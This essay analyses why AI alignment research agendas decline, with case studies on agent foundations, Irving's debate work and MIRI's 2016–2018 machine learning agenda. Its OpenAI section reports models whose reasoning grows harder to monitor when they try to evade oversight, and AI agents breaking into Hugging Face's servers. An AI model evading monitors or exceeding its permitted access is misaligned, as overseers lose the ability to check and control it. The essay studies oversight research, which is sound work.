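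Ought's own reports support only "inconclusive", but forum readers seem to have drawn a stronger conclusion. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question on LessWrong, took it as known that Ought's attempts at factored cognition had failed and had made many people pessimistic. The person asking also made the good point that Ought wanted pieces of work that people could complete quickly, which IDA doesn't require. Week-long pieces might succeed where ten-minute ones fail. The question drew no comments, which is some evidence that few people were interested but very little evidence about whether the idea could work.

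In a 2026 discussion, another forum user suggested a different reason for the lack of uptake. They thought language models had turned out not to reason well enough for iterated amplification to increase their abilities indefinitely. In their view, AI companies were therefore relying mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The user wondered whether the problem was with the models, human reasoning or reasoning itself.

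One reply blamed all three to some extent, but mostly the last. Even excellent reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and observing the world often takes far less effort than working out the answer by thought. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until prediction fails, no matter how many copies of a model work on it. This objection will outlast the complaint about language models, which gets weaker as they improve. But it applies to the most ambitious version of amplification. An overseer checking an AI's plan with the evidence available needs much less than unlimited ability.

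The same person noticed that verifiable-reward training shares a step with amplification: a model solves a problem slowly, and training then teaches it to solve such problems faster. So developers may have adopted half of the agenda, but they left out the part that mattered for alignment. A trusted person was supposed to supervise every step, and instead a computer checks the final answer. Judged by the problem it addresses, most of this work would not count as uptake.

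Arb Research lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind, which at least shares the aim of helping people supervise systems they couldn't check alone. An investigator would need to read the team's papers to see whether any describe building an overseer through repeated rounds. On the evidence so far, loss of promise explains the original algorithm's decline better than Christiano's changes of focus do. There is much less evidence on the broader idea, since Ought's experiments were too small to settle it and few people seem to have tried since.

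### Agent foundations without MIRI

Agent foundations is the theory of idealised reasoning and agency. Abram Demski works in this field on "tiling agents", the question of when an AI that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that made it safe. He connects this to trust, because an AI that trusts its own future reasoning has less reason to make harmful changes to itself.

MIRI was the agenda's main home until 2024, when it closed the team even though the researchers wanted to continue. MIRI had announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. In the comments, someone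 speaking about MIRI's plans said its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed.

Another commenter found this puzzling because MIRI was campaigning to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and the point of a halt is to use the extra time for work such as the theory MIRI had just stopped funding.

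In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He set up a page where people could fund him directly and expected to continue much the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He also wanted to work more openly, because MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling burned out and, he thought, had slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback. Secrecy would also have kept outsiders from taking up the work, so a lack of uptake during MIRI's private years is especially weak evidence against the agenda.

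Finding a new home took time. Supporters set up an organisation called AFFINE to raise money for several former MIRI researchers, but it raised fairly little, and individuals kept applying for grants separately. One supporter drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the team he decided that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

By 2026, Resolution had a team working on agent foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would join him there. Their projects include a theory of concepts, work on trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit experienced researchers first, then interns and junior staff, and to try using AI to speed up their work.

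Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the champion of debate. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever. The grant funds the whole organisation, so it is only indirect evidence of what Coefficient Giving thinks of agent foundations.

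Work continues elsewhere too. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is closely related, and John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to learn the same concepts. In January 2026 a former MIRI employee began full-time alignment research and set out to understand Wentworth's ideas. This is a small exception to Soares's observation that capable people stay out of one another's programmes, although the former employee was still waiting to hear about a grant.

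### What a host's withdrawal can show

MIRI ended the researchers' salaries and institutional support, but they kept their unwritten knowledge and could choose whether to continue. Demski continued without a secure income, which is good evidence that he still believed in the agenda. A champion's departure can't provide this kind of evidence, because the champion has stopped working on the agenda.

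This check also distinguishes an agenda's dependence on an institution from its dependence on particular people. Agent foundations continued without MIRI from 2024 to 2026. But Demski and Garrabrant, who came from the old team, now make up two-fifths of the new one, so we don't know whether the agenda could continue without them.

MIRI's decision to stop is still evidence about the work's promise, and stronger evidence than if it had run out of money. One forum commenter argued that others should give the decision some weight because MIRI had enough money to continue and long experience of the field. Another agreed that the work MIRI had been funding was unlikely to yield much, but thought it a mistake to conclude the same about all agent foundations work, and was optimistic about natural abstractions.

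Gillen agrees with MIRI that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety research in general. But he thinks it is still worth adding to the knowledge alignment will need. On both views, the agenda's promise depends heavily on how much time is left, so a successful campaign to slow AI down would make MIRI's abandoned research more valuable.

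Resolution's hiring will probably increase the amount of published work on agent foundations, but most of that increase won't come from outsiders taking up the work. New recruits become the champions' colleagues, and Resolution initially has a single funder, so their papers will reflect one foundation's decision as well as their own interest. Stronger evidence would come from people who take up the problems while paid by someone else.

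## Learning from departures with outside causes

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the agenda lost its institution but kept its researchers. To measure what a champion contributes, we instead need a natural experiment in which an agenda loses its champion for reasons unrelated to the agenda's promise. If a champion dies in a car crash, for example, the state of the agenda didn't cause the death, so agendas that lose champions this way should be about as promising, on average, as agendas that don't.

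### What an accident would reveal

The earlier example of 100 invented agendas, half with good prospects and half with poor, shows how much this helps. Suppose this time nobody chooses to leave, but accidents remove ten champions from each half.

| Prospects | Champion | Agendas | Chance of decline | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | stays | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Good | lost | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Poor | stays | 40 | 80% | 32 |
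| Poor | lost | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Of the 20 agendas that lost their champion to an accident, 13 (65%) declined, compared with 40 (50%) of the other 80. The gap of 15 percentage points equals the true average effect of losing a champion, which is 20 points for a good agenda and 10 for a poor one. An outsider could therefore estimate the effect correctly without knowing any agenda's prospects. When champions chose whether to leave, the same comparison gave a gap of 48 points, although their departures had raised the decline rate by only 12.

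We can learn much less from one accident than from 20. After an accident, 65% of agendas declined, but 50% would have declined anyway. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the chance that a particular decline would not have happened without the accident is therefore (65 − 50)/65, or 23%.

A dismissal unrelated to the agenda's promise can be as informative as an accident, but only if the employer's reason affects the agenda solely by removing the champion. A company that lays off a researcher to save money may also cut the team's computing budget, which would shrink the work even if the champion had contributed nothing. The departure should also be unexpected, so fixed terms like those at ARIA are a problem because their end dates are known in advance.

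### What happened when 452 scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied enough deaths to average across them. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American workforce, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. At least 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness.

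The economists defined each star's fields using the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, a database of medical research. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. For each one, the algorithm found other papers with similar subject keywords, titles and abstracts, and together these formed a small field. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship, so it was no more likely to pick a friend's paper than a stranger's. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, had 12 last-author papers from the five years before he died in 2003, and the algorithm found 72 articles related to one of them, on how yeast forms spores. The 452 stars had 3,076 fields in total, and each field contained an average of 76 papers by the year of the star's death.

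To find comparisons for each field, Azoulay and colleagues looked in the same journal and year for papers by stars who survived. The two stars had to be within five years of each other in age, and their papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. The matching produced 31,142 comparison fields. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. The economists left the stars' own papers out of all the counts, so a field would not appear to decline just because its star had died and stopped publishing.

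These are the average changes after a star's death, relative to the matched fields:

| Who did the work | Papers | Federal grants behind the papers |
|---|---|---|
| The star's past co-authors | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% | +4.7% |

Neither total change is clearly different from zero. The total number of papers could stay roughly steady despite the large fall among co-authors because co-authors wrote only about 11% of them. Weighting the co-authors' fall and everyone else's rise by their shares of the papers gives 0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6, or about +5.4%, close to the measured total. Both changes grew over the years, and the fields had shown no unusual trend before the deaths.

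The raw counts show why a decline after a departure isn't enough evidence that the departure caused it. In both sets of fields, output peaked about two years before the death, or the matching date for stars who lived, and then fell. Part of this pattern probably comes from the method, which builds every field around a paper from the star's last five years. The fields whose stars lived shrank faster than the fields that lost a star, so someone who looked only at the second group could mistakenly blame the deaths for the decline.

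An earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) looked only at co-authors. As Azoulay and colleagues summarise it, co-authors' output dropped after a star died, particularly if their separate work was on topics similar to the star's. That study could not separate the effect of losing a colleague from the effect of working in a field that had lost its leader. The later results suggest that the personal connection mattered, because people in the same fields who had not co-authored with the star published more after the death.

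### Who the newcomers were, and why they had waited

The newcomers' papers included highly cited work. Among people who had never written with the star, output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, and output in the next 4% rose by 26%. Output in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before, not from the star's established rivals. They worked on its central topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers citing nothing else in the field increased by 14%, while those citing at least some of it did not increase. The problems therefore kept attracting work, but much of the new work did not build on the star's. If a champion's approach fades while others take up the same problems in their own way, the agenda has not declined in the sense used here.

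Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were unwilling to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. After the stars died, outsiders' output rose by 13% in the fields of the more heavily cited stars and by only 4% in the rest. The stars had rarely been in a position to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and three others edited journals.

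The star's circle may have kept some outsiders away even after the star's death. Among the fields of the more eminent stars, work by outsiders rose by 22% where the existing papers were relatively varied, but by 7% where they closely resembled one another. It rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, and showed no clear change where many had. These comparisons are only suggestive, because even if deaths are unrelated to promise across all fields, they may be related to it within some of these smaller groups, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

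The study has two more weaknesses, neither serious. A star with a long illness has time to choose successors, but the main results held separately for sudden and expected deaths. The economists could also identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or held federal grants, so they must have counted some foreign and industrial co-authors as outsiders. If those co-authors' output fell as other co-authors' did, the true rise among outsiders was larger than 8.6%.

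### Smaller fields and living champions

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They note that the life sciences seldom have the tiny research teams of pure mathematics. Much of theoretical alignment resembles pure mathematics in this respect.

Whether a field's total output falls after it loses its champion depends on what share of its papers the champion's co-authors write. In the study, co-authors' output fell by 20.7% and other researchers' output rose by 8.6%, so total output would fall if co-authors wrote more than about 29% of the papers. If they wrote 80% of the papers in an alignment agenda, the same two changes would reduce total output by 15%. Like the study, this calculation excludes the champion's own work, which can be a large share of the total in an agenda as small as Kosoy's.

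Outsiders are also scarcer in alignment than in medicine. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty in 2015, so a field that lost its star could draw on many people with relevant training. Few people could take over an agenda in mathematical alignment theory. Even if outsiders responded just as strongly, an 8.6% increase on ten papers a year would be less than one extra paper, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

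But the study does suggest an alternative to Soares's explanation of why capable researchers stay out of one another's programmes. Some may be reluctant to join an agenda while its champion dominates it, in which case newcomers should appear after the champion leaves. If differing intuitions keep them away, as Soares thinks, newcomers will not appear even then. Alignment has had too few departures with clearly outside causes to tell which explanation is right.

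The comparison is even harder when the champion is still alive, because someone who has changed jobs can still influence the agenda. They can advise a successor, which reduces the damage, or announce that the whole approach was a mistake, which increases it. Either way, the departure doesn't show what would happen if the agenda lost its champion completely.

Champions can also return to an agenda. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. While there, he co-wrote the prover-estimator protocol for debate. An investigator who relied on his plans would have recorded him as leaving the agenda shortly before he did some of his most important work on it.

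### Irving's move to Resolution

Irving's exit from AISI in 2026 looks more like a natural experiment, because he gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Campion's study is a reason for caution about such explanations, since official files cited personal factors far more often than the leavers did. Irving was also staying on as an adviser, so he had a reason to be tactful. But he called AISI his favourite job to date and described mixed feelings about leaving, and nothing in his account suggests that he left because of a dispute or a disappointing result.

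Irving's family can explain why he left London, but not what he chose to work on next. He could have joined an AI company in the Bay Area, but he became cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours. In his farewell post, he said he had been wrong to believe that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies. That change of mind made a new non-profit more attractive, and it might eventually have led him to leave AISI even without a family reason. His move is therefore a fairly good natural experiment for AISI, which lost a senior researcher for reasons that seem unrelated to its work, but a poor one for debate, because he was free to take that agenda with him or drop it.

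AISI probably lost less alignment research when Irving left than his reputation would suggest. He estimated that he began by spending about 80% of his time on a narrow area, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, he spent only about 20% on narrow work, which had shifted to alignment, and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams. AISI's alignment research therefore lost roughly a fifth of one person's working time. His advice may have been worth more than those hours, but he planned to keep giving some of it.

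The institute had also become less dependent on any one group. It had started a safety case team shortly after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams covering different kinds of risk. Irving used his farewell post to look for an experienced research director to replace him. This was an orderly plan for a handover, but it doesn't prove that the handover worked.

Debate research has also continued without him, as in the October 2026 paper by Li, Xun and colleagues. Some of that work may have begun before he left AISI, so it is better evidence that others can lead the research than that his departure had no effect.

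At Resolution, Irving will have to divide his attention between debate and other work. The organisation's first projects cover learning theory, scalable oversight (the wider area that includes debate), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Irving explained this range by writing that "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". That is a modest estimate of debate's promise, but it doesn't mean he has lost faith in it. If six independent approaches each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Someone who believed this would spread their effort even if debate looked no worse than before.

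Resolution's size creates another difficulty, because its large grant lets it hire people away from both AISI and the groups an investigator would compare AISI with. Azoulay and colleagues removed any comparison field that overlapped with a field that had lost a star, but alignment groups all recruit from the same small pool. If AISI's output fell after Resolution hired some of its staff, the cause might be the loss of those recruits rather than the loss of Irving. If the comparison groups shrank as well, AISI would seem to have held up better than it had. The first thing to collect is therefore a list of everyone Resolution hires, with their previous employer and what they worked on there.

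### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were closely identified with chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of danger. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors, called this oversight imperfect but promising and warned that it might not last. According to TNW (2026), around forty researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI signed it.

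In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work at the company. Korbak joined to work on monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn about a model's conduct, and helped investigate why it had declined in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni also worked on monitorability, as well as on alignment tests and on getting AI companies to agree on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang co-led the safety case programme, so her departure is mainly relevant to a different line of work.

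OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. The company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few details.

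Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said she had asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's email, but it had not done so. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

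Neither side says that the research had stopped being promising, so the dismissals are more informative than most resignations. But they are not clean natural experiments on either side's account. Two of the three disputes arose from work with outsiders on investigating or preserving oversight. If OpenAI objected to how the researchers did that work, whoever takes it over may face the same restrictions. If Balesni is right about the motive, the company might also give the research itself less support. In both cases, the agenda could suffer from a change at OpenAI that would have harmed it even if the three had stayed.

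Monitorability was also falling before they left. TNW had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model was trying to evade oversight. This may have made relying on written reasoning as a safeguard less promising. It could also have made research on preserving that safeguard more promising, because there was now a problem to fix. An investigator should track the two separately, because one might reasonably shrink while the other grows.

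### What OpenAI and others have published since

OpenAI has continued to publish on the subject. In March it published a more optimistic result, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without writing down their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in model design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will probably be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, although both measures are imperfect.

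The November study appeared less than seven weeks after the dismissals, so most of the research must have come before them. Korbak is one of its 15 authors, listed with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. The study would very probably have appeared whether or not the dismissals had damaged the team, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about that damage is close to 1.

The author list is more useful as evidence about staffing. None of the other 14 has a note like Korbak's, which suggests that most of them were still at the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a senior adviser on the study and had also signed the 2025 position paper, so the agenda still had a powerful supporter there. OpenAI also described monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases, so Wang's former area had not disappeared either. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*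 listed close monitoring of models' behaviour among the company's safeguards for internal use. These policy statements don't show how many people now do the work, though.

Other groups have published as well. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) cites Korbak's position paper and studies how training with badly chosen rewards makes reasoning less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that is more informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. If that also works on the largest models, some of the loss that OpenAI expects may be avoidable.

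Both projects probably began before October, so they are unlikely to be a response to the dismissals. They suggest that the agenda had spread beyond OpenAI before the three lost their jobs. They count as outside uptake only if none of the researchers had previously worked with Korbak or Balesni. The usual rule about co-authors is too strict here, because it would make everyone who signed the position paper an insider, including people at competing companies. It would be more sensible to count as insiders only those who had done research with Korbak or Balesni.

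### What to look for by the end of 2028

Because papers lag behind the work they report, output in 2028 will be more informative than output in 2027, especially alongside staff lists.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes less on monitoring written reasoning, while other groups publish more | The dismissals, or a change of priorities at OpenAI |
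| Output falls everywhere as written reasoning becomes less informative | Loss of promise |
| OpenAI replaces the three and its output holds up | The agenda did not depend on them |
| AISI's alignment output falls, but its former staff do similar work at Resolution | The work moved and did not decline |
| AISI's alignment output falls, although few others left and its funding held | Irving's departure |
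| Resolution drops debate while it still has plenty of money | Loss of promise, at least in Irving's opinion |

If Korbak and Balesni continue their research at another organisation, a fall in output at OpenAI will overstate the damage to the agenda. The same would be true of AISI if its staff moved to Resolution. If similar output falls everywhere, an investigator will still need to find out whether monitoring has become less useful or only less fashionable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes an indicator for each. If AI companies published these indicators regularly, anyone could track part of the agenda's promise without relying on the opinion of a champion or an employer.

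The first row of the table would be good evidence against loss of promise. If a decline at OpenAI alone had a 50% chance of happening when something at the company damaged the work, but only a 10% chance when the whole agenda lost promise, the likelihood ratio would be 5. But the same decline would barely help show whether the damage came from losing the three researchers or from a change in the company's priorities, because that likelihood ratio would be close to 1. To separate those causes, an investigator would have to find out what happened to the colleagues who stayed. If they kept their posts and computing power but achieved less, the loss of the three is the better explanation. If OpenAI moved them to other projects, the agenda would probably have declined there even if the three had stayed.

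## A worked case: MIRI's machine learning agenda, 2016 to 2018

Nobody will be able to judge the effects of Irving's move or the OpenAI dismissals for a couple of years, but MIRI's machine learning agenda faded almost a decade ago, and the people involved wrote an unusual amount about it at the time. MIRI announced the agenda in July 2016, with Jessica Taylor in charge. A year later she and one of her three co-authors had left, and at the end of 2018 MIRI reported that it had cut back the work. Some of the documents suggest that the problems had stopped looking promising, and others suggest that the departures caused the decline.

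### The eight problems

The agenda assumed that very capable AI might arrive within a couple of decades and resemble a more powerful version of the machine learning of 2016. Taylor wasn't confident of this, but thought it plausible enough to deserve serious attention. The aim was to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out a large, useful task, such as curing cancer, without causing a disaster on the way. In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she explained several of the problems with a robot that makes sandwiches:

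| Problem | What a solution would let an AI system do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask for help when its training examples don't settle a case, such as whether a tiger counts as a cat |
| Robust human imitation | Do a task as a person would, with no hidden differences |
| Informed oversight | Help people to judge its work, for example by listing the books its story copies from |
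| Generalisable environmental goals | Aim for a sandwich in the room, not for a camera image of one |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid things that only technically count as sandwiches, such as toxic ones |
| Impact measures | Choose plans that change little else in the world |
| Mild optimisation | Settle for a 99.9% chance of a sandwich |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to stop people switching it off, or to gather money and computers |

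Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that came with guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes" and that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed.

Taylor made her most concrete attempt on the first problem. She started from an existing method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. It answers when they all agree about a new case and asks a person when they don't. Suppose it starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is true. If the person's answers are never noisy, each one rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake. If none of the 1,000 is true, the surviving hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer.

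Taylor tried to relax that assumption. Suppose the system starts with beliefs Q, which are wrong, and that there are better beliefs P, which nobody knows. She assumed only that Q contains a "grain of truth", so that for every possible rule *f* for labelling cases:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

If *k* is 100, a disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance under Q has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance under P. In the talk, Taylor said early results suggested that a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings. By mid-2017 she thought the whole line of work was probably a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that.

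### What happened when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Taylor begins drawing up the list of problems, after talks with Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and others |
| 27 July 2016 | MIRI announces the agenda and promises it about half of its research time |
| About September 2016 | Taylor works on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics |
| October 2016 | MIRI describes Taylor as leading the new programme |
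| November–December 2016 | She studies why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree |
| January–February 2017 | She works on how idealised prediction methods could give rise to harmful agents |
| February–April 2017 | She works on strategy and on how groups form beliefs |
| 21 March 2017 | Soares predicts "limited" progress in the areas that include most of the agenda |
| By 16 June 2017 | Taylor explains in a forum post why she has stopped |
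| 4 July 2017 | MIRI announces that it will do little work on the agenda for a year |
| July 2017 | MIRI's newsletter reports that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire have left and four researchers have joined |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep most of its research private by default |
| End of 2018 | MIRI's review of 2017 calls the work "less obviously tractable" |

Taylor describes what she did instead in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the 2016 paper's initials). She dated the last two items in her list to 2016, but they must be from 2017, because the agenda did not exist in January 2016 and the items follow others from autumn 2016.

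She published the post at least 18 days before MIRI first announced her exit. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed it as new on 16 June. In the post, she wrote that she was not currently working on the agenda, described it as a project at MIRI, and said nothing about leaving the organisation. We don't know when she decided to leave. She may have already planned to when she wrote the post, in which case it could partly be a justification for leaving.

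If departure means ceasing to work on an agenda, though, Taylor departed well before July. She wrote that she had mostly done other things while officially in charge, which she admitted "made the official story somewhat misleading". By her account, she began to drift away about seven weeks after the launch, so dating her departure by the July newsletter would put it about nine months too late.

Other records support much of her account. She co-wrote the logical induction paper, which MIRI announced on 12 September 2016. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* mentions her write-up of the case for MIRI's other research programme and links it to an earlier post about MIRI's differences with Christiano. In the spring of 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* listed her as one of three people working on the dangers of idealised prediction.

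Taylor's work on logical induction is weak evidence that she had lost faith in the agenda, because the commitment to that work probably came before the agenda's launch. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which launched the agenda, already promised news of a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty within weeks. The logical induction paper, about 130 pages long, still had to be finished, and two of the agenda's four authors, Taylor and Andrew Critch, were also co-authors of that paper. An earlier commitment is a less likely explanation for the later detours, because the paper was out by November and Taylor still didn't return to the agenda.

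### Why Taylor stopped

Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She and her colleagues had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. They usually argued that a problem was solvable because humans avoid a known flaw in an existing method, so a better method should be possible. She contrasted this with MIRI's agent foundations work, where researchers had begun with a strong intuition that a particular kind of solution existed. That intuition can be wrong, she noted, but it gives researchers a definite idea to test.

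The agenda also aimed to solve the whole alignment problem, including what goal to give a system, so its researchers faced every difficulty at once. She had come to think several of the problems were philosophically hard. When she imagined a solution to one of them, she couldn't picture what the premises or the conclusion of the proof would be.

Her last explanation was her own strong preference for theory over experiment, which she called a personal bias and wasn't sure the field as a whole should share. The eight problems "turned out not to be very amenable to purely-theoretical investigation", because nobody had a clear mathematical standard for recognising an answer.

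Taylor's stated reason passes the usual tests of credibility because it is specific and reflects badly on Taylor, who had picked the problems. But only part of it concerns the agenda's promise. Any successor would have struggled if the problems were philosophically confused, but if they were merely hard to solve with theory alone, someone who liked building and testing systems might have done well. Taylor could not find that out by setting the problems aside.

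Some of Taylor's other changes of mind weren't specific to this agenda. She had become sceptical of working to any fixed agenda, and thought that agent foundations, Christiano's programme and a rival list from Google and elsewhere each contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of the task. Doubts about agendas in general are weaker evidence against this one than doubts specific to it would be. She had also stopped giving much weight to whether outsiders could understand the research, which had been a significant point in this agenda's favour. She still recommended the 2016 paper to newcomers and continued to think about how to use machine learning systems safely.

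The agenda also never had much of a trial. Taylor, who led it, said it was her main focus for about half a year, part of which she spent writing the paper. She said that she and other researchers had thought about many of the problems and understood them slightly better, but still vaguely. A hopeless agenda would produce one probable dead end and some vague improvement, but a good, difficult agenda would produce roughly the same in its first year.

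### What MIRI predicted before the exits

Soares's forecast is useful because he recorded it before anyone had announced a departure. MIRI scored its progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and classed most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 in both for 2016, but gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. The area that included logical induction got a 5. Soares predicted a 1 in both error tolerance and value specification for 2017.

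This looks like a leader who had noticed falling promise, but his forecasts combined how easy progress would be with how many hours MIRI planned to spend, and Taylor was already spending hers elsewhere. He was also too pessimistic about Vingean reflection, which is about how a system can trust a more capable successor. He predicted a 1, and MIRI later gave the area a 4 under a new name. A predicted 1 had also become a 4 the year before. Nobody can check his forecasts for error tolerance and value specification, the two that matter here, because MIRI had regrouped its research by the time it compared predictions with results and gave neither area a separate score.

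Soares does not seem to have known that people were leaving when he predicted little progress, since MIRI had apparently budgeted for them to stay. The spring strategy update, published about two months before the July announcement, forecast spending of $2.25 million for the year. In its review of 2017, MIRI reported spending just under $2.1 million and said that the largest deviation from the plan came from the agenda's researchers moving on, "on good terms", to other projects.

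The same documents rule out two outside causes, a shortage of money and a loss of relevance. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, including $1.01 million that a cryptocurrency investor gave on 30 May. By MIRI's own reasoning, the agenda also became more relevant shortly before MIRI began to do less work on it. In the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff decided that advanced AI would probably come sooner than they had thought, and they gave more weight to scenarios in which it resembled current machine learning. MIRI had designed the agenda for those scenarios.

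### Exits, new hires and secrecy

MIRI gave its reasons in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI said it would put relatively little work into the agenda over the next year because LaVictoire and Taylor had left and Critch had taken leave. This left only Yudkowsky of the paper's four authors.

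The agenda had depended on these people from the start. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session in October 2016, a MIRI leader, apparently Soares, said that the new agenda was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views, not a change in strategy. He, Yudkowsky and a colleague had written the agent foundations agenda when they were the only full-time researchers, and Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch wrote the new one after they joined. If MIRI took up agendas because of the researchers it hired, we should expect an agenda to end when the researchers who wrote it left.

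The four new researchers could have taken over. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* named them as Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, and said that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" with the arrivals and departures. But MIRI had not recruited them as replacements, and they had interests of their own, as Taylor had. MIRI had hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff by the spring update. A 2016 newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, reported that Demski had accepted a post, subject to finishing his doctorate. Benson-Tilsen was a co-author of the logical induction paper.

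MIRI does seem to have preferred other work. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it described starting new research directions, much of which it kept secret, while continuing with agent foundations. In its spring update, MIRI had said it would keep the exploratory research private until at least late 2017, to avoid helping anyone build advanced AI sooner and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of publishing each result. Writing for outsiders also took up researchers' time. In November 2018, MIRI made non-disclosure the default for most of its research.

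The policy makes a count of publications almost useless for this case. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside review, found that MIRI's publications showed a smaller turn towards machine learning than expected. That could mean that MIRI did little of this work or that it published little of it. We know the work declined mainly because MIRI reported it. In its review of 2017, MIRI described a reduced focus on the agenda and explained that the work had been "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far", although it considered the problems highly important and its staff kept returning to them.

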